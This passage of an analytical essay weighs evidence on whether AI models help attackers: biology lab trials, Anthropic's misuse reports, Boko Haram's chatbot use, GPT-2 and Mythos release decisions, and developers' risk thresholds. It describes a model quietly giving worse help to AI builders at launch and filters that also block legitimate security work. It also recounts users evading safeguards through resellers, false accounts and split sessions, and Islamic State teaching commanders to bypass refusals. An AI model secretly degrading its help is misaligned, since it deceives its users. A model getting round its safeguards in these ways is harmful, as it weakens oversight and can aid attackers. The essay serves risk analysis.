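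A higher score may still not bring an attack much closer. Markers give partial credit, so a plan can earn 64% of the marks and still contain an error that would stop the project. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, even the best plans were not fully workable. Planning is also the step an attacker was already likely to manage. These trials are good evidence that models improve written plans, but the objection about laboratory skill is about carrying them out.

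### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of that objection. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the outcome of this same trial. Between late June and late August 2025, 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

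The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet along with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 in August. All the models had their safety filters turned off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment.

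The five tasks were to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, get cells to produce a harmless virus, and measure a quantity of genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

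| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers had chosen completion of the core sequence in advance as the main test, and the group with models did slightly worse on it. That group did better at keeping cells alive. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among people who attended regularly, the figure is 2.5%, but the trial made many comparisons, and at least one will usually look impressive by luck.

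The main result depends on very few people. If two more participants with models had finished the sequence, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. They calculate that, with so few finishers, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

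The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that a person with AI help is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI does help. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

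The combined analysis, which accounts for differences in ability, puts the ratio for finishing all three core tasks at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task ratio of 1.42 would give nearly 3, but that assumes a person's success at one task is unrelated to their success at the next.

These ranges include both no help and a doubling, but they leave little room for the elevenfold increase that Righetti's scenario assumes for science graduates. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist in two months.

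The trial is much weaker evidence against the argument from expected deaths, which needs only a small improvement in attackers' chances. In the earlier invented example with an expected toll of 50,000 deaths a year, a model that made attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed would add 20,000 expected deaths a year. A ratio of 1.4 looks modest to someone asking whether chatbots make beginners far more capable, but alarming to someone who accepts the rest of that calculation, which the trial can't confirm or refute.

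### Where the beginners got stuck

Few participants finished, but those with models tended to get further. Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step. The model group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. In a six-month trial, more of them might have finished, or the same people might have remained stuck at the same places.

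Results on the tasks participants found easiest and hardest challenge both sides of the dispute. Growing cells requires clean technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that specialists expected beginners to learn only from a mentor. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor. This counts against a strong version of the tacit knowledge objection, that nobody learns such work alone.

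Assembling DNA relies more on information that people can write down, yet here the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones. So bad advice was part of what held beginners back, and better models could remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues say that newer tools built for biology already make fewer such errors.

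The trial's conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything or hide what they were doing, and did the tasks separately without combining them into one project. An attacker without these advantages would be less likely to succeed. But the trial may also understate how much the models can help, because participants could use them only during their sessions, and someone highly motivated might learn to use them much better.

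The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the study's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and the researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model, which limits how far a funder's interests could have shaped the result.

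In the only other comparable trial, *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers saw some sign of benefit from AI, but with so few participants it could easily have been chance.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using the models of 2026, or one that measures what any model adds for trained biologists. The first gap matters because developers now have to decide about models newer than those in the trial, and the second because people who already know how to work in a laboratory are the most likely to complete an attack.

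### How a model can beat virologists and barely help a beginner

Results from the Virology Capabilities Test appear to conflict with those of the laboratory trial. Götting and colleagues published the test in 2025, with 322 questions about troubleshooting practical problems in virology, many of them with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts. Participants in the laboratory trial also had access to o3, so a newer model can't explain the difference.

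One explanation is that an expert wrote the question. Each question in the test describes in technical language what somebody did and what went wrong, and includes the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details are relevant, or may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Beginners are also more likely to miss a mistake in the answer, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues. Esvelt observed something similar in a small 2025 study of trained biologists making predictions about an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, partly because false statements misled them.

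Participants also used the models less fully than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Yet people who used the models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not measurably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting good help from a model may take skill that four hours of training doesn't provide.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle a dish of cells may teach a beginner more than reading even an accurate description. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less useful, while people without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

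Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, examines the help models give separately from laboratory work. It compares novices who had several models with novices who had none, on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so even without laboratory work, novices did not get all the help the models could give.

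The gap between a ratio of 4.16 on a computer and 1.42 in a laboratory suggests that physical work further reduces the help a model gives. The comparison exaggerates this reduction, because a ratio can't rise as far when people already do well without the model. In the internet group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio on that task would have been only 1.81 even if everyone in the model group had succeeded. A fourfold improvement is possible on a hard written test where people without help get few answers right.

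A model's high test score may be a better guide to how much it can help someone with training than someone without. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that people had improved an existing laboratory procedure by carrying out suggestions from one of its models. Trained users can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may get more of the useful information a model can provide. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial gained more than the students, which is slight evidence for this.

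### Biologists who hid their use of Claude

Trials can't show whether anyone wants to misuse a model, so that evidence has to come from actual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which biologists used or tried to use its models for research that could also help someone make a weapon. The company withheld names, countries and technical details.

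| Research | What Claude did | What the safety filter did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to two weak models |
| How one family of viruses disables the body's defences | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Let the work through |
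| Venom molecules, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalogue and a program for designing new molecules | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic describes these users as working scientists, whereas most misuse scenarios involve a novice. It does not claim that any of them meant harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people recognise a natural threat early or design a vaccine, but it can also help someone make a weapon.

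The users hid by reaching Claude through resellers, rented American servers and accounts in invented names. Anthropic does not offer its service in the regions where they worked, so a scientist there with entirely peaceful aims would also have to hide to use it. It is more troubling that the first project was intended for a military research institute, and that the researcher in the last case told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in official reports. When Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

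Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, drew a stronger conclusion. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He may be right about some of them, but the details Anthropic published are compatible with both readings.

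How much Claude helped is also unclear. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help in the bird flu case, because the researcher was using Anthropic's weakest models. The company is judging its own product, and nobody can observe how the project would have gone without Claude. A grant application written in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but the scientist still has to do all the experiments.

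The cases are more informative about safeguards. In the first, the operators of a platform serving dozens of researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, but they were back within days. One company's refusal clearly achieves less when another company will answer, as people who count only added risk would expect. In the bird flu case, by contrast, the filters forced the researcher to use weaker models for weeks, so restricting the stronger ones probably reduced the help available.

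The same report describes a case where the purpose was plain. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, dividing the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed what it was for. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the requests. After test-firing a guided rocket, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. This is the kind of repeated troubleshooting that Amodei worries about in biology. But the group already had hardware and engineering expertise, and Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon.

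### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied AI users whose violent intentions are undisputed. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, she interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram for *"God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI"*, which the university published on 10 July 2026.

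The former members described an organised effort. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions set up dedicated AI units, and that Islamic State representatives taught commanders how to get past the chatbots' refusals. Members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that members had been using AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks.

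One objection to the misuse scenarios is that violent people lack the patience for long technical work. That may be true of an impulsive loner, but a group that trains its commanders and assigns specialists to the task has shown that it can persist. The interviews do support the sceptics on the choice of weapon, though. Some members said the group had considered weapons of mass casualty in the past, but the use of AI they described was for conventional fighting. This is consistent with Olvera's view that AI gives violent people little reason to switch weapons.

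Whether AI made the group deadlier is much harder to establish. The Bulgarian news article *ИИ учи терористи как да бъдат по-добри* ("AI teaches terrorists how to be better") reports that the study itself says it can't assess this. One man told Juelich that the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and lose 60, and learned from AI that 20 fighters in small coordinated teams often did better. He may be right that AI prompted the change in tactics, but the group may instead have learned these lessons from its losses.

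Another account shows that advice can fail in practice. A faction used AI to work out how its fighters could copy a film stunt and jump over trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen died in training and eight managed the jump. It is unclear from the account whether the instructions were bad or no instructions could have made the stunt safe for beginners.

The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 with people who had already left, so they describe older models. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, ran a more recent test. Juelich writes that in November 2026 it reported getting viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. This shows that the safeguards failed at the planning step, but nobody tried to carry out the plans.

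For explosives, the Bulgarian article also cites a March 2026 technical report from GovAI, which Righetti co-wrote. The report concludes that the help current models had given to people misusing explosives was uncertain but probably limited, and warns that AI may be more useful to criminals and terrorists for hiding from the police. None of the laboratory trials would have measured that kind of help, because nobody in them had to avoid getting caught.

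## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models held back

The two best-known cases of a developer withholding a finished model are GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in February 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public in the seven years between. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019, and Jack Clark, who ran its policy team, later helped found Anthropic.

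### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways malicious people might use it: to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI feared that deceptive text would become cheap to produce, a much milder scenario than one user causing a disaster such as a biological attack.

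The company published a small version of the model and withheld the largest one, along with the training code and data. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences. It released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest.

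| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by the largest version |

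OpenAI also let outside researchers study the larger versions before their release. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small final increase as a reason for releasing the full model. This is an added-risk argument, because it compares the full model with the version OpenAI had already released in August. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

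*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but most of them seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the initial interest to press coverage. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and concluded that there was minimal evidence of misuse. They also acknowledged that the most capable attackers, such as groups working for states, are very hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

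The digital rights group EFF left open whether withholding GPT-2 was correct, but objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, a charge that KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed within weeks of the announcement. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding the model. It argued that earlier tools such as Photoshop were a poor comparison, because faking had never been so easy and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

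### What the absence of harm shows

OpenAI did not see the harms it had feared after it released the full GPT-2 model in November. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, the nine-month delay may have given others enough time to prepare, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. The lack of visible harm therefore doesn't show that the delay was useless.

The absence of serious harm after GPT-2's release is some evidence that the model wasn't dangerous, but the evidence is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose somebody thought in February 2019 that GPT-2 had a 20% chance of causing serious harm if OpenAI released it immediately, and that nine months of preparation had a 50% chance of preventing that harm. They would then expect a 10% chance of harm after the delay. If no harm appeared, they should lower their estimate that an immediate release would have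 caused serious harm from 20% to about 11%. A developer also can't treat the absence of harm as proof that the delay worked.

Replication is a better reason to doubt that the delay achieved much. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. One student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, while two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that they could. By November, other developers had released larger models. In the last months of the delay, a determined person could therefore get most of what OpenAI was withholding from other sources. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

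The protections were not ready when the delay ended. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The delay gave researchers time to learn this, which was one of its purposes.

A staged release can also end early by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After GPT-2, most developers stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them.

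### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to find out how hackers could use its models, tried a new model called Mythos and was staggered by what it could do, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Davies (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous*, says the company was worried about cybercriminals and spies.

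Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Its longer-term plan, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, was to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

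Under this plan, Anthropic could name the protections it was waiting for, which were repaired software and better filters. GPT-2's delay met this condition only partly. But Anthropic also chose who would get the head start. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board make such choices, partly so that outside testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

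Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

These were the company's own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had early access, also tested the model independently. Mythos Preview completed expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete them before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would require about 96% success at each step. But ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere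 from 7% to 65%.

The software attacked in the institute's tests had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. The tests are good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, but they don't show how often it would succeed against a well-protected company.

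### Why computer attacks differ from biological ones

The objection about tacit knowledge relies on the gap between having correct instructions and carrying them out successfully. With software, this gap can almost disappear, because a working program acts as soon as somebody runs it, even if that person doesn't understand it.

| Obstacle | Biological weapon | Computer attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
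| Materials | Supplies, equipment and somewhere to work | A computer, an internet connection and money for the model |
| Practical skill | A person has to do the physical work | The model can write the program and run it |
| Testing | Slow, and failures are hard to explain | Often immediate, on the attacker's own copy of the software |
| Delivery | A separate set of skills | A way into the target's systems and past their defences |
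| Protection | Vaccines and treatments take a long time to develop | A repair may take days, but owners still have to install it |

Testing may be the most important difference. Unlike a failed laboratory culture, a faulty program often fails within seconds and leaves an error message, which a model can read before trying again. A model can therefore do a lot of trial and error in an afternoon if the experiments consist of running code.

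An attacker still has to reach the target, which may not be connected to the internet or may sit behind other systems. A flaw in one program may be useless if another layer of security stops the attacker. Failures also matter more on a real network than in a simulation. An attacker who gets five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a closely watched network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. Breaking into a computer also doesn't by itself kill anyone, and to cause mass harm through a power grid, for example, the attacker would need to know how that particular grid works.

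An episode in June 2026 shows how easily people can overlook these conditions. Senator Mark Warner said the head of US Cyber Command had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. Many people online thought a real breach had occurred. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which government testers reportedly used the model themselves. Shashank Joshi, the journalist who had quoted the remark in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to take it literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. An outsider would lack most of those advantages.

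Defenders can also act more quickly than in biology, but finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used open-source tool curl, wrote that he spends hours a day on vulnerability reports produced with AI. A few weeks' head start therefore helps a company with a large security team more than it helps a volunteer.

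### Warning or sales pitch

Many security specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, pointed out that the company had not published error rates. A tool that finds every real flaw is much less impressive if it also reports thousands that don't exist. Schneier (2026) explains in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that someone would then have to sort the real findings from the false ones, so an attacker would still need skilled people. Security contractors had reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, but that doesn't show how many of the findings they didn't review were false alarms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized Anthropic for basing its claim of thousands of severe flaws on those 198 reviews.

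Anthropic later published more figures, which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer broke down. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 findings, and 90.6% of those, or about 1,590, were real. A false-alarm rate of about one in ten would be low, which answers much of Khlaaf's criticism, though the checked findings may not be typical of the other 21,000. Ottenheimer is right that only the checked findings support a confident count, but even 1,590 real flaws is a large number.

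Other criticisms concern how much risk the model added. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, collects several of them. Ottenheimer's blog noted that the model's success rate on the Firefox test fell from 72.4% to about 4% without the two unusual flaws it had mostly exploited. Anthropic's documentation acknowledged the drop. The company AISLE reproduced one of the model's discoveries with eight open-weight models, the cheapest of which costs a few cents to run. This result is relevant to added risk, but finding a flaw is much easier for people who already know that it exists and roughly where it is.

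Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop the WannaCry attack in 2017, objected that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find the 27-year-old flaw, in an operating system so rarely used that few researchers had a reason to look. He also thinks defenders have far more money for AI than criminals do. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals, but less so about states, for which $20,000 is trivial.

A company may also have a commercial motive for calling its product too dangerous to sell, because doing so tells customers and investors how powerful the product is. David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of advisers on technology, accused Anthropic of "a history of scare tactics", and Alex Stamos, a security specialist, joked about its "marketing schtick", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026). Both men still took the threat from AI hackers seriously. Quanta Magazine's *Why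 Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes the charge more broadly, arguing that AI companies volunteer reports of their models' alarming behavior and that the resulting stories may be better advertising than anything they could buy.

Ottenheimer's blog went further and called Project Glasswing regulatory capture disguised as restraint. On this view, the restriction protects the market position of Anthropic and its large partners. Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time, at a valuation of about $380 billion. According to its risk report, Anthropic also kept using the model heavily for its own programming. It therefore kept one of the main commercial benefits of a model its competitors couldn't buy.

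### Replies to the marketing charge

One reply is that Anthropic gave up revenue. For two months it sold its best model to about 50 organisations when it could have sold it to everyone. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it lost. The $100 million of free use it promised is a weaker sign of sacrifice. According to an Economist article that Mint republished, Anthropic's revenue had reached $30 billion a year by April, which makes $100 million a little more than one day's income, and partners would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for the previous model. Holding the model back may also have improved Anthropic's reputation, and the published figures don't show whether that gain was larger than the lost sales.

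Confirmation from outside Anthropic is more persuasive. The UK institute had no product to sell, and Google, which competes with Anthropic, joined the project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-generated security reports had suddenly gone from obvious rubbish to worth reading. But he noticed this before the announcement, so it is better evidence that AI models in general had become dangerous than that Mythos was exceptional. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, says that many of his colleagues regard the model as "pretty much more of the same". He also warns that security companies and corporate security chiefs have their own reasons to stress the worst case.

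Defenders need time whatever Anthropic's motives are. If the flaws are real, repairing them before attackers have an equally good tool prevents harm, even if the company also enjoys the publicity. Willison thinks calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but still considers the extra time a reasonable trade-off. The case for withholding the model does depend on how soon rivals catch up. If equivalent open-weight models arrive in a few months, defenders have only those months to make repairs, which makes the work more urgent but limits what withholding can achieve.

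In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, doubted in April that the model was as bad as people feared, but credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". He also endorsed the view that outsiders can't separate real concern from marketing while companies alone decide what to release and what to disclose. The error rates support this view, because Anthropic had the data from the start and critics had to wait for it to publish them.

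### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, and Claude Mythos 5, for users who already had access to the preview. The two are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI later used a similar arrangement when it restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. In Fable 5, separate filters check for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. When a filter flags a request, the model either refuses it or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

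Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Marcus stopped giving the company the benefit of the doubt. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" and notes that the 2019 announcement of GPT-2 lists Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark as authors. He says that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the April warning, and that the danger vanished just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) adds that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before the release.

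The timing fits Marcus's account, but it also fits the plan Anthropic announced in April to release models of this class once it had better filters. Only vetted users could use the model's full hacking ability, so the public did not get what the company had withheld. Whether the release was consistent with the warning therefore depends on how good the filters are. Anthropic says it tested them extensively against attempts to bypass them, and Dianne Na Penn, one of its product managers, told Nolan that the company released the model because it was confident in the safeguards. Independent tests of the filters would be much better evidence than the company's confidence or the date of its filing.

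Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, but that figure doesn't show which users were affected. A security engineer checking her own company's code may trigger a filter all day, even if a novelist never does, because searching for flaws to repair looks much like searching for flaws to exploit. Penn acknowledged that the filters would stop some harmless requests at first. Anthropic had earlier announced a verification programme for security professionals, which could help those who qualify.

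The angriest complaints were about a restriction that had little to do with terrorists or hackers. At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse help to people building advanced AI systems, without telling them. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the model so that it refused openly or handed requests over to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* considers it reasonable to have separate restricted and public models, but objects that the company was still hindering people who might compete with it. The filters also cover distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. These two restrictions support the charge of market protection better than the April delay did, because they cover work that a competitor would do and that most bioweapon or hacking scenarios don't involve.

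Three days after Fable 5's launch, the Trump administration issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. The suspension is not evidence that anyone misused Fable 5 or got past its filters, and three days of public use were too few to show that the filters worked.

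## How developers decide whether to release

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough, and released Fable 5 once it thought its new filters were adequate. Outsiders had to take both judgements largely on trust. The leading developers publish their capability thresholds and say how they will respond if a model reaches one, partly to make such decisions less arbitrary. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of a 2026 rewrite of its policy, gives the example of stricter protections for a model whose knowledge of biology could help people create weapons.

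### From a scenario to a rule

A scenario such as "a terrorist uses a chatbot to start a pandemic" is too vague to test, so a company first writes a threat model, for example a science graduate with modest savings who wants to copy a known virus. It then sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give that person significant help, and chooses tests that should show whether the model meets it. If the results are worrying enough, the company adds safeguards, limits who may use the model, or delays the release.

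The resulting rule leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, refers to models that "significantly help" people make weapons, but doesn't quantify "significantly". Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. An outsider who had a set of test results couldn't work out from the policy what the company will do.

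Biology is the field where tests fall furthest short of showing whether a model has reached a risk threshold. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but confirming a jump in biological ability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, adds that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

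### Who is supposed to get the help, and how much

The companies' biological thresholds differ in the person each company has in mind and the baseline against which it measures the model's help, though they look similar. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, and Meta's 2025 framework as applied to its Code World Model in May 2026.

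| Company and level | Who gets help | What they could then do | How much help counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates from top universities | Design and use a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | The model replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
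| OpenAI, High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | The model makes it possible |
| Google DeepMind, first level | People with low to medium resources | Cause harm on a severe scale | Enough to add to the expected harm |
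| Meta, CB1 | People with low or moderate skill | Obtain medium-impact biological or chemical weapons | More than comparable open models already give |
| Meta, CB2 | People with high skill | Obtain high-impact biological weapons | More than comparable open models already give |

OpenAI's "novice" and the person in Anthropic's lower threshold both already know some relevant science. Participants in Reflection's trial of Beam had no scientific background, so they were less capable than the attacker either company imagines. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial matched the companies' descriptions more closely, since half of them came from biological sciences.

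Developers can reach different conclusions about the same model because they compare it with different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta compares its models with the open models already on the market, so its baseline changes as rivals release better ones. A model that gives a science graduate much more help than a 2021 search engine, but no more than last year's open models, could reach OpenAI's High level and still pass Meta's comparison.

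Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to the calculations of expected deaths. To apply it literally, the company would have to estimate both what the model can do and how many people would attempt an attack, and no laboratory test can measure the number of attackers.

Companies also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated definition of help with novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification. The new definition is easier to apply but seems harder to meet. A model that saved such a team a year of work without replacing its leading specialist would arguably have met the old definition but not the new one.

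### Who has to prove what

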